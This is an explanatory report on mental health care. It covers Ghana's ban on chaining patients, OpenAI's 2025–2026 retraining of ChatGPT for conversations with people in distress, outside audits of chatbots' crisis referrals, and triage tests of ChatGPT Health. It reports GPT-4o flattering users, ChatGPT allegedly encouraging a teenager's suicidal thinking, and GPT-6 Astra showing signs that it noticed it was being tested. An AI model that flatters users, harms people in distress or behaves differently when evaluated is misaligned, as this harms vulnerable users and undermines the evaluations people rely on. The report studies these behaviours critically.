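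Nobody knows whether the ban reduced chaining nationally, because nobody counted the people in chains before or after it. Human Rights Watch visits only a few camps, which are probably not typical, and if visitors find fewer chains, the camps may simply have had more warning. The evidence on enforcement is clearer. The act requires a committee in each of Ghana's 16 regions to inspect places that hold people with mental illness. By 2022 only five regions had a committee, and two of those committees had made a single visit each. As of July 2024 the authorities had held no one to account for chaining. The chief executive of the Mental Health Authority blamed a lack of money, and the levy the act envisaged to fund mental health care did not exist.

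Malawi could leave enforcement to village chiefs, but in Ghana inspectors would have to find the chained patients, and those freed would need somewhere to go. The ban may have needed hospital places and community nurses, and families turn to the camps because these are scarce.

### Health workers who would rather not confront a prophet

Some officials who could have enforced the law chose not to. *Rights as Relationships* (Read, 2019) describes how about 60 trainee mental health workers visited a prophet in the Ghanaian town of Kintampo in December 2016. He had shackled patients to trees behind his church, and one patient told the trainees that he had not eaten for days. The trainees were appalled, but most shared the prophet's Christian faith, and they would have to work alongside men like him. Read argues that health workers avoid confrontation to preserve a relationship through which they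 might gradually change what healers do.

The act outlaws coercion by healers but also urges health workers to collaborate with them. When Read began her research in Kintampo ten years earlier, the town had no mental health workers. By 2016 it had at least ten, but the prophet's methods and popularity appeared unchanged. Researchers, charities and health educators also invited him to their meetings as an important local figure, which Read says exposed more people to his work. The invitations could plausibly have made him seem more legitimate and brought him more patients, though Read did not count his patients.

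The nurses' weekly visits also gave the trial's healers a kind of official approval. Gureje and colleagues did not measure whether this brought the healers more patients or drew families who might otherwise have gone to a hospital. But the nurses saw patients regularly and brought medicine that could calm a violent one. By contrast, the prophet in Kintampo received invitations and advice, which gave him little practical reason to change.

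### Prospects for shared care

Both sides have reservations about working together. *Traditional and faith-based healthcare in the management of psychotic disorders in Africa* reports that Ghanaian healers, patients and relatives fear disrespect and undue criticism from health workers, while health workers fear the harm traditional treatments can do. In Sudan, most of the 108 psychiatrists and trainees interviewed saw no role for traditional methods in treating psychosis.

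Disability rights advocates object to coercion by either healers or clinic staff. ICJ's *Ghana* (2024), a statement on the International Commission of Jurists' website, reports that a UN committee asked Ghana to revise the Mental Health Act's provisions on forced treatment and institutions. Unchaining patients would not satisfy that request if they still could not leave or refuse the drugs.

Ghana now has just over 80 psychiatrists for more than 35 million people, according to The Standard, and the Mental Health Authority has begun training faith leaders. Emmanuel Asampong, a clinical psychologist at the University of Ghana, wants to go further and "bring them on board, just as we did with traditional birth attendants", so that healers send patients with danger signs to hospital. Under this proposal, healers would give up some of their patients, whereas in the trial they kept every patient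 and the nurse visited the healers.

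## ChatGPT's 2025 changes to how it answers people in distress

Unlike the nurses who visited each patient every week in the trial in Nigeria and Ghana, ChatGPT can only urge people to seek help themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to do this more reliably, and to respond better to delusions and to people who had come to depend on it emotionally. OpenAI made this upgrade without an order from any regulator. The model improved a great deal by OpenAI's own scoring. Researchers outside OpenAI later found that chatbots almost always refer a suicidal user to help in their first reply, but that many drop the subject as soon as the user declines. Nobody has shown whether the changes improved anyone's mental health.

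### The Raine lawsuit

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide that April. He had confided in ChatGPT for months, and his parents argue that it encouraged his suicidal thinking and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. Both accounts of what ChatGPT wrote could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still write something harmful a few messages later.

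OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most*, published the same week, that it was already working on emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. So the lawsuit did not start the work, though it probably made it more urgent.

The company also said that its staff review the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and may inform the police. It did not report users at risk of harming themselves, because it considered those conversations too private. This policy is reasonable, since some people use chatbots because they are afraid to tell a professional, and a chatbot that called the police might drive away the people who most need to talk. But it also means that nobody steps in when such a user ignores the chatbot's advice.

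More lawsuits followed. OpenAI reported that by February 2026 a court had joined a number of them into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file others. Lawsuits put pressure on a company but do not establish what a good answer is, so OpenAI had to decide that for itself.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI started by writing detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to different types of sensitive conversation. Each sets out the answers the company does and doesn't want from the model. One covers psychosis and mania, and another covers suicide and self-harm. A third covers emotional reliance, meaning signs that someone has become attached to ChatGPT at the expense of other people, their obligations or their own well-being.

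More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI with the changes, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, others rated the answers of different models, and others advised on the approach. OpenAI then used the guides in post-training, the stage at which developers adjust how a model behaves after its initial training.

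OpenAI published example replies from the retrained model. In one, a frightened user believes that aircraft overhead are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model answers that no aircraft can do that, suggests ways to calm down, and recommends talking to a professional, a trusted friend or the American crisis line, 988. In another, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them.

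OpenAI also changed the product around the model. ChatGPT now moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, points users to more crisis lines, and suggests a break during long sessions. In September 2025, OpenAI gave parents controls over their teenagers' accounts. In February 2026, it announced a "trusted contact" feature, which lets an adult name someone for OpenAI to notify if the user seems to need support.

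The trusted contact comes closest to the nurse's visits, because another person hears about the problem without the user having to ask for help in a crisis. But users have to name the contact beforehand. Many people turn to a chatbot because they don't want to burden anyone, so those who most need a trusted contact may be the least likely to name one.

### How OpenAI scored the new model

OpenAI tested the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Automated graders checked the answers against the guides. In the technical supplement, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, language models do this grading. The company also estimated how often ChatGPT fell short in real conversations and asked clinicians to compare the new model with the older GPT-4o.

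| Area | Previous GPT-5, answers meeting OpenAI's standard | Updated GPT-5 | Estimated fall in substandard answers in real use | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% (677 answers) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% (630 answers) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | About 80% | 42% (507 answers) |

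In the automated tests, substandard answers fell by 61% for suicide, 89% for psychosis and 94% for emotional reliance. The clinicians' ratings show smaller gains, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model than the one used as the baseline in the automated tests. The ratings also can't separate the effect of the October changes from any improvement GPT-5 had already made over GPT-4o. The announcement gives only the relative fall in undesired answers. A 50% fall, for example, could mean a drop from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%.

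A score of 97% means that the answers match OpenAI's guide. It can't mean that nearly every clinician would approve of them, because clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of the answers.

The tests may also exaggerate the gain because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 90%, although neither is better. OpenAI's test was less extreme, since the older model scored 77% on suicide, but some of the improvement may still come from this effect. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The estimates from real conversations avoid this problem, but they depend on OpenAI's software finding rare conversations and grading them correctly.

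Long conversations were a known weak point, but OpenAI also reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of them, which it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

### The scores in 2026

The improvement did not carry over evenly to later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card*, a December 2025 document on the model's abilities and risks, also includes scores for the earlier GPT-5.1 models. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 68.4% on the mental health test, while the faster GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3%. Their successors, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Instant, scored 91.5% and 99.5%.

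In 2026 OpenAI added a harder kind of test, in which a program plays a user in distress and adapts to the chatbot's replies over a long conversation. The score is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's safety policies. These scores aren't comparable with the 91% from October 2025, which measured whether answers were what OpenAI wanted, not just whether they followed its policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the results for ChatGPT's everyday models up to August.

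| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The self-harm score jumped in June and fell back in August. Between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI acknowledged that the drop in the score was statistically significant but released the model anyway, because undesirable answers had not become more common when it tried the model with real users. It promised to investigate why the two results differed. The decision to release the model may have been reasonable, but it did not require outside approval.

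Scoring each reply separately also makes long conversations look safer than they are. If failures occurred at random, a conversation with 20 replies would have an 88% chance of containing at least one failure at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, and a 49% chance at the June rate. Real failures probably cluster in fewer conversations, so the true figures would be lower. The test conversations were also deliberately difficult, and OpenAI ran its usual safety tests without ChatGPT's extra safeguards.

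The August document also included the company's first published tests of how its models respond to teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm but only 80.8% on eating disorders, so it broke the rules in about a fifth of those difficult cases. The model it replaced had scored 63.5%.

In September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the more powerful GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as the GPT-5.6 models they followed. OpenAI also reported significant gains for Astra in conversations where the user's intent to self-harm is apparent only from the exchange as a whole.

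### What chatbots do when the user refuses help

OpenAI's figures show how well its models follow its own rules. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested what 17 chatbots from eight companies do after a user declines a recommendation to seek outside help, which those figures do not directly measure (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). Each conversation opened with a message about suicidal thoughts, which clinicians had written at three levels of severity, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, for instance with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user kept declining until the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had refused ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history. Each chatbot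 went through 150 such conversations.

In 99.7% of the conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply, almost always naming a specific service. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In one such conversation, Claude Opus 5 first gave crisis line numbers and then, after a single refusal, replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

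Repeating a referral ten times is not necessarily better care. Gemini asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models asked about safety in almost every reply after a refusal, but rarely mentioned outside help again. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help through an average of 8.17 refusals and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the change of subject, which looks better than the Gemini or Claude results.

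Suicide prevention courses teach ordinary people to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them with it. None of the chatbots did all of this. Persuading someone involves finding out what holds them back, but only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help asked about this.

The chatbots responded only slightly to how serious the danger was. When the user stated an intention to act, the chatbots kept recommending help through an average of 1.26 more refusals than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. They were also far more likely to return to the subject of help after the conversation had moved on.

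The newer version stopped recommending help sooner in all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, and persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines. That same month, OpenAI reported no significant change between its GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Sol and Luna in its simulated conversations. These results are compatible because a chatbot can stop recommending help without breaking a rule.

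It is unknown whether stopping referrals sooner hurts anyone. Someone who has refused a phone number nine times may stop typing when it appears a tenth time, and Nepal and colleagues call the right response an open question. Their simulated user had no age or history and always refused in the same words. The researchers tested the models directly, without the instructions and safety layers that companies may add in their apps, so ChatGPT itself may behave differently. A language model judged which replies contained a referral, but a second model's judgments matched 98.6% of the time.

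### Delusions, moderate risk and flattery

A direct statement of suicidal intent is the easiest kind of distress for a chatbot to detect. Earlier studies that Varadarajan and colleagues reviewed found that chatbots answered questions about suicide appropriately when the risk was very high or very low, but departed from experts' judgement at intermediate levels of risk. Chatbots also responded less safely than clinicians to messages that contained delusions. Many of these tests used a single message, so they would miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which chatbots worsened users' psychological vulnerabilities as a conversation went on, though newer models did so less often.

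Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots for teenagers' use. Its assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), was published 18 days after OpenAI announced its changes. It found that chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still rated the overall risk "unacceptable" because they could not safely handle the full range of conditions, including ongoing anxiety and depression. The assessment covered teenagers' use of several products, so it does not measure the effect of the October update. But it fits the other evidence that chatbots do best with explicit talk of suicide, which companies have worked on hardest.

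Excessive agreement is harder to test with a script, because it may consist of many small concessions. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 73.8% of participants had experienced it, and of 15 chatbot behaviours it had the strongest correlation with bad outcomes after a conversation, at 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect link. The correlation for generic or repetitive answers was 0.37. People who felt worse may remember a chatbot's faults more readily, so these correlations don't prove that the faults caused harm. But they suggest a possible problem with OpenAI's upgrade. A standard crisis message is a generic answer, so a reply can meet the company's criteria and still leave someone feeling unheard.

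### Whether people follow the advice

A referral helps only if the person acts on it, and there is reason to expect that most do not. Nepal and colleagues point out that most people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide don't call it. Many patients discharged from hospital after a suicidal crisis miss their follow-up appointments. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help.

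The direct evidence on chatbots comes from the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, which found no clear link between chatbots referring users to professionals and users contacting one. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no difference, but the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 1.86, so the survey could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Users whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. That suggestion was also more strongly linked to contacting a professional than a professional referral was. Friends may help people get to a doctor, but chatbots may also suggest friends mainly to users who have mentioned some.

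The survey also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. On average, they ranked highest a reply that acknowledges the person and then gives crisis resources. They were split over connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% last. Participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that pointed to outside help, but those with several signs of high risk hardly preferred them. Designers who follow the average user's wishes could therefore build a chatbot that puts off the people in most danger.

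OpenAI's October announcement reports how often the model gave the right answer, but not how many users contacted anyone as a result. OpenAI is better placed than anyone to find this out, for example by asking users who agree to a follow-up.

### A randomised trial among Afghan women

Few controlled trials have measured how general chatbots affect symptoms. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a small one from January 2024. Researchers randomly assigned Afghan women to talk to GPT-4, to talk to a "supportive listener", which was GPT-4 with instructions to respond with empathy, or to wait. About 20 women in each chat group talked to their chatbot for an hour. All the women filled in a standard questionnaire on anxiety and depression before the chats and a week after.

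The women who talked to the supportive listener improved more than the other two groups. Both chat groups used the same underlying model, so the instructions seem to have made the difference. This gives some support to the idea that a company can improve a general chatbot's effect on users without building a separate therapy product. But the trial was very small, and one hour of conversation is very different from months of private use. The women on the waiting list also knew they had received nothing, which can make people report less improvement. The trial came before the October 2025 changes, so it cannot show their effects.

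A better trial would randomly assign consenting users to the old or the new version of ChatGPT and ask about their symptoms some months later. OpenAI already tests new models with real users before a full release, so it has much of what it would need to run one. Researchers would have to find an ethical way to include people at high risk.

### Why outside tests are stronger evidence

In the West Bengal trial, the teachers did not know which illnesses the actors would present, and no village doctor recognised an actor. OpenAI's scores lack these protections. The company wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it, chose the test conversations and ran the grading. This does not make the scores false, but if the guide is wrong about what helps people, the error would enter both the training and the test, and the score would still go up.

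Outsiders also cannot check what the tests contain. The programmer Simon Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about them beyond the category names.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. When OpenAI reran its employees' coding tasks to see how GPT-6 Astra would behave, the model's written reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 8.83% of them, compared with 0.75% in the original work. The model may notice simulated distress more or less often than it notices simulated coding tasks.

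Nepal and colleagues avoided some of these problems because they wrote their own script and had no stake in the result. A closer equivalent of the standardized patient would use the ordinary ChatGPT app from ordinary accounts, and clinicians would grade the answers without knowing which company or version produced them. Outside tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, the month after the audit's conversations took place.

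Even a perfect blind test would measure only a chatbot's answers, not users' outcomes. The West Bengal trial had the same limit, since its patients were actors who were not ill and so could not recover. But other trials have tested aspirin for chest pain, so a village doctor who gives it is probably helping. It is much less certain that a good reply from a chatbot leads to a better outcome. Varadarajan and colleagues report that none of the clinical evaluations of general chatbots has been shown to predict safety or outcomes among real users at high risk.

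### Whether the wish to keep users limits improvement

West Bengal's village doctors learned to give better treatment but kept selling unnecessary medicines, probably in part because they profited from the sales. OpenAI may face a similar conflict, because it benefits when people keep using ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. The company later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

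Referring a suicidal user to a crisis line costs the company very little, so it is unsurprising that chatbots now do it reliably. Discouraging people from relying on ChatGPT could cost OpenAI more. The company nevertheless made emotional reliance one of its three priorities and reported a higher score there than on the other two, which is evidence against the view that it fixes only what is cheap. More recently, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, its new voice model scored 96% on self-harm, up from 89%, but 82% on emotional reliance, down from 88%.

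Outside evidence is mixed too. Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. All but the three that recommended outside help most persistently offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies after a user refused it. A company might design a chatbot to do this to prolong conversations, but a kind listener might also offer to keep talking. Commercial interest also doesn't explain which chatbots kept recommending outside help. Google has as much reason as any company to keep its users, yet its Gemini model continued to refer them elsewhere for the longest.

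Users do not necessarily want flattery either. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed people about what matters in emotional support from a chatbot. Respondents ranked honesty about the chatbot's limits first of seven qualities and emotional warmth last, and they objected to excessive agreement more than to any other behaviour. People may still give flattering replies a thumbs-up in the moment, which would explain how a company that trains on such ratings ends up with a chatbot its users say they don't want.

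The harms of dependence may take months to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, because those users spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 completed the second survey, and people whose lives were getting worse may have sought out companions for that reason. General chatbots may also have weaker effects. But if dependence does harm people this way, a test that grades one reply at a time would miss it, since each reply might be kind and accurate.

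OpenAI can see whether a safer model leads people to talk to ChatGPT less. Its October announcement gave no figures on this, so outsiders can't tell whether the company accepted any drop in use to make the model safer, or rejected changes that would have reduced use more.

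## ChatGPT Health: whether a health label changes how far people trust a chatbot

The October 2025 update changed how ChatGPT answered people in distress, but OpenAI still marketed it as a general-purpose chatbot. In January 2026 the company opened a section called ChatGPT Health, where people can connect their medical records and ask about them. The name alone could have a legitimacy effect, making people trust the advice more without improving it. Experiments on other health products suggest that official approval raises trust and makes people less interested in a second opinion. None of these experiments tested OpenAI's label. Among the people who first had access to ChatGPT Health, most health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT.

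### What OpenAI launched, and what changed in July

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT for understanding test results, preparing for appointments and planning diet and exercise, and says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health, and over 260 physicians had helped OpenAI judge its answers. At first only a small group had access, and others joined a waiting list. OpenAI released it more widely on 23 July, with *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

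| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A small group of early users | Logged-in adults, on free and paid personal plans |
| Where | Supported countries outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | United States |
| What users can connect | US medical records, Apple Health, and apps such as Function, MyFitnessPal and Peloton | Apple Health, records from US hospital systems, One Medical and Function Health |
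| Where ChatGPT can use the connected data | Only in the Health space | In any conversation, if the user allows it |
| What OpenAI keeps out of model training | All conversations in Health | The connected data and conversations that use it |

OpenAI dropped the separate space because people often didn't use it for their health questions. Among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, even though the January version was meant to suggest moving to Health whenever a health question came up. Health questions often arise in the middle of something else, such as planning a meal.

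In January, someone who talked about depression inside Health knew that OpenAI would not train its models on the conversation. Since July, as the last row shows, that protection has depended on whether the conversation uses connected data. If a person has connected nothing, OpenAI may train on the conversation unless they have opted out, as with any other chat.

Users' health data has less legal protection than a patient might expect. HIPAA, the American law that makes doctors and insurers keep patient information confidential, does not cover consumer products like ChatGPT Health, as OpenAI's head of health told reporters. Medical Economics (2026) adds that a court could order OpenAI to hand over the data.

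Neither announcement mentions mental health. Tech Brew's *Dr. ChatGPT will see you now* (2026) pointed out the omission at the January launch. According to OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, an imported record can include anything in the person's file, which for many people includes a psychiatric diagnosis or a prescription for antidepressants. ChatGPT may have access to a user's bipolar diagnosis, but neither announcement explains how it should use that information.

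### Experiments on approval and endorsement

The clearest evidence that official approval raises trust comes from a study of an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for the app. The labels varied in whether they mentioned a regulator's approval and in seven other details, including whether they mentioned an endorsement by medical experts.

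When the label mentioned approval, participants had 1.73 times the odds of rating their intention to use the device higher, and 0.63 times the odds of rating their desire for a second opinion higher. If half of patients would otherwise have used the device and half would have wanted a second opinion, these odds ratios would change those shares to about 63% and 39%. Expert endorsement raised trust less than approval did, with an odds ratio of 1.30.

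Trusting an approved device more is reasonable, since a regulator has presumably checked it. The worry is that a label can attract trust without such a check. ChatGPT Health has no regulator's approval, only a health name and OpenAI's statements about working with physicians. These are closer to the expert endorsement, which had the smaller effect. Findings about a heart monitor may also not apply to conversations about grief.

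In interviews for *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, several people said they would trust a health app more, and share more with it, if a doctor or regulator backed it. One said that if a therapist recommended an app and it worked well, "I don't think I'd question the data that is being collected."

But an official voice can also make people more careful. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, gave 61 community health workers in rural India the same chatbot advice in four styles: neutral, a description of what other workers usually do, stories from fellow workers, and the voice of the health department. The workers liked the health department's voice least, but it helped them tell good advice from bad. In clear-cut cases, they trusted 90.5% of the correct advice given in that voice and only 9.1% of the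 wrong advice. They liked the stories best, but often believed the advice in them when it was wrong.

These were trained workers who already knew the department's rules, and patients might defer to an official voice instead of checking what it says. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the label is the main danger. Many people talk to ChatGPT as they would to a friend, and a friendly manner may win more undeserved trust than the word "Health" in the sidebar.

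### Warnings and privacy controls

Warnings might lower trust if other labels can raise it. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports a lab study in which people gave health information an average trust score of 3.67 when it was labelled as coming from AI and 3.80 when it was labelled as coming from human professionals, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The text's actual source had a larger effect in the opposite direction, with AI-written text scoring 3.85 and human-written text 3.62.

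A reminder that the adviser is a machine therefore seems to lower trust only slightly. This is not quite a test of medical disclaimers, which warn that the advice may be wrong or that the user should see a doctor. OpenAI's July announcement includes such a warning, but that does little for people who never read the announcement, and chatbot users may see no warning when they ask a question.

Privacy controls may change how much people reveal to a chatbot. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 American adults who use chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Participants imagined confiding in a chatbot about anxiety, low mood or a troubled relationship, and rated how particular controls would change their willingness to do so. Being able to delete what they had written increased their willingness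 most. Opting out of model training helped less, partly because participants found it hard to understand. An extra login step seemed safer to them but made them less willing to talk.

ChatGPT Health offers some of what these users wanted. If someone disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already mentioned in a conversation stays until the user deletes it. Participants often doubted that such controls would work as promised. Kwesi and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people with more control over their data may reveal more of it, which increases their exposure. All of this concerns what people expect to do. Revealing more might help a person who has told nobody about a problem, provided the chatbot's answer is good.

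### Tests of its advice on urgency

Trust in ChatGPT Health would be less worrying if its advice were reliable. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the product two days after its launch. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with test results or other measurements and one with only symptoms and history. They varied details such as the patient's race, sex and difficulty in getting care, which produced 960 answers. In each answer, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already agreed on the right level, and in half the cases only that level was acceptable.

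| Right advice | Answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

The 33 missed emergencies came from only two conditions, with 28 asthma attacks and five cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health often identified the warning signs but then discounted them, for instance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 answers about textbook cases such as stroke. The false alarms were less serious, since most sent a healthy person to an ordinary appointment and none sent one to an emergency department.

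An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The objection has some merit, because the researchers told ChatGPT Health to choose a level without asking questions, whereas a real user could answer a question about their breathing.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered by giving the original cases, without the variations in race, sex and so on, to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency cases, 17% of the models' answers to the original prompt were not urgent enough. The figure was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases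 with a single letter.

Every free-text answer scored as a miss advised the patient to be seen the same day, often adding that they should go to an emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The judges had to score this advice as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no option between that and emergency care. A physician who reviewed some of the answers also doubted that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency. The original rate of 52% is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT Health would endanger real patients. But the experiment does not show that the product is safe either, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use ChatGPT Health in their region, and none of the formats allowed a second message.

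Their figures also allow a rough comparison between ChatGPT Health and chatbots without a health label. On the 60 cases in their original form, ChatGPT Health gave acceptable advice 80.0% of the time, and the six general models averaged 81.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT Health because the general models were mostly newer, but it gives no sign that the product with the health label judged urgency better.

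OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT Health since January and reports that its newer models are better at recognising urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ordinary ChatGPT-5.5 on respiratory questions. Its advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, compared with 8 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for xAI's Grok 4.1. The cases differed from those in the January test, so the figures can't show how much ChatGPT has improved.

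### Suicidal thoughts and psychiatric emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health with messages written as if from people with suicidal thoughts. It was supposed to show a banner with the 988 crisis line, but the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 messages, and its appearance did not match how serious the danger was. One message triggered the banner in all 16 runs, but it never appeared when the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message.

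Blood tests don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide. ChatGPT Health is designed to bring such results into the conversation, so this failure could matter more there than in an ordinary chat. The written answers to that patient still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. Other researchers found in September that chatbots almost always refer a suicidal user to help in their first reply, so the banner may have been less reliable than the text beneath it. A new test is needed to establish whether OpenAI has fixed the fault.

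Users can't rely on a chatbot's confidence to spot its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) had the chatbots rate the urgency of psychiatric cases and their own confidence in each rating. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 that underestimated an emergency.

### Drawing people from clinicians, or moving existing use somewhere safer

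Indian doctors feared that giving village doctors training would make them look legitimate, and the trained providers in West Bengal did attract more patients. A health label on a chatbot could have the same effect, leading people to use ChatGPT instead of seeing a professional. Tech Brew worried that an official health feature could give users false confidence in its answers. In the heart-monitor experiment, approval made patients less interested in a second opinion, which gives this worry some support.

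OpenAI's experience fits that fear less well. Early users were presumably keen on ChatGPT Health, yet most of their health conversations still took place outside it. The number of people asking ChatGPT about health each week rose from over 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July, but only a small group had the new section, so the label can't explain much of that growth. In the January test, the advice was more likely to send a healthy person to a doctor than to keep a sick one at home. If a label increased trust in that advice, clinics might see more patients, many of whom did not need to come.

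The case for the label is that if the same 230 million people will ask anyway, it is better that they do so where OpenAI encrypts their records more heavily and keeps them out of training and advertising. Connecting records might also improve the answers. In the January test, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9% when the case included measurements, mostly because ChatGPT Health stopped sending healthy people to the doctor. It missed slightly more emergencies with measurements, though that difference could be due to chance.

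This argument is weaker for mental health, because a chatbot can learn little about despair from a blood test or step count. The extra safeguards mainly protect data, and since July they no longer cover someone who starts talking without connecting anything. OpenAI also says it trains the models behind health conversations throughout ChatGPT. That is sensible, but it means people don't need the labelled section to get better answers.

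OpenAI could have used the January waiting list to find out which effect is larger. It could have chosen at random who got access first, as the West Bengal researchers did with their course, and asked everyone on the list some months later whether they had seen a doctor or therapist. OpenAI's July announcement reports where early users had their health conversations, but not whether they saw clinicians more or less often. Researchers could test the label alone more simply, by showing people identical answers with and without the Health heading and asking what they would do next.

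## Illinois and the states that followed: banning AI therapy

OpenAI could add a health section to ChatGPT without any regulator's approval, but several American states now restrict what such products may do or claim. In August 2025 Illinois made it illegal to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Nevada had passed its own law two months earlier, and five more states followed in 2026.

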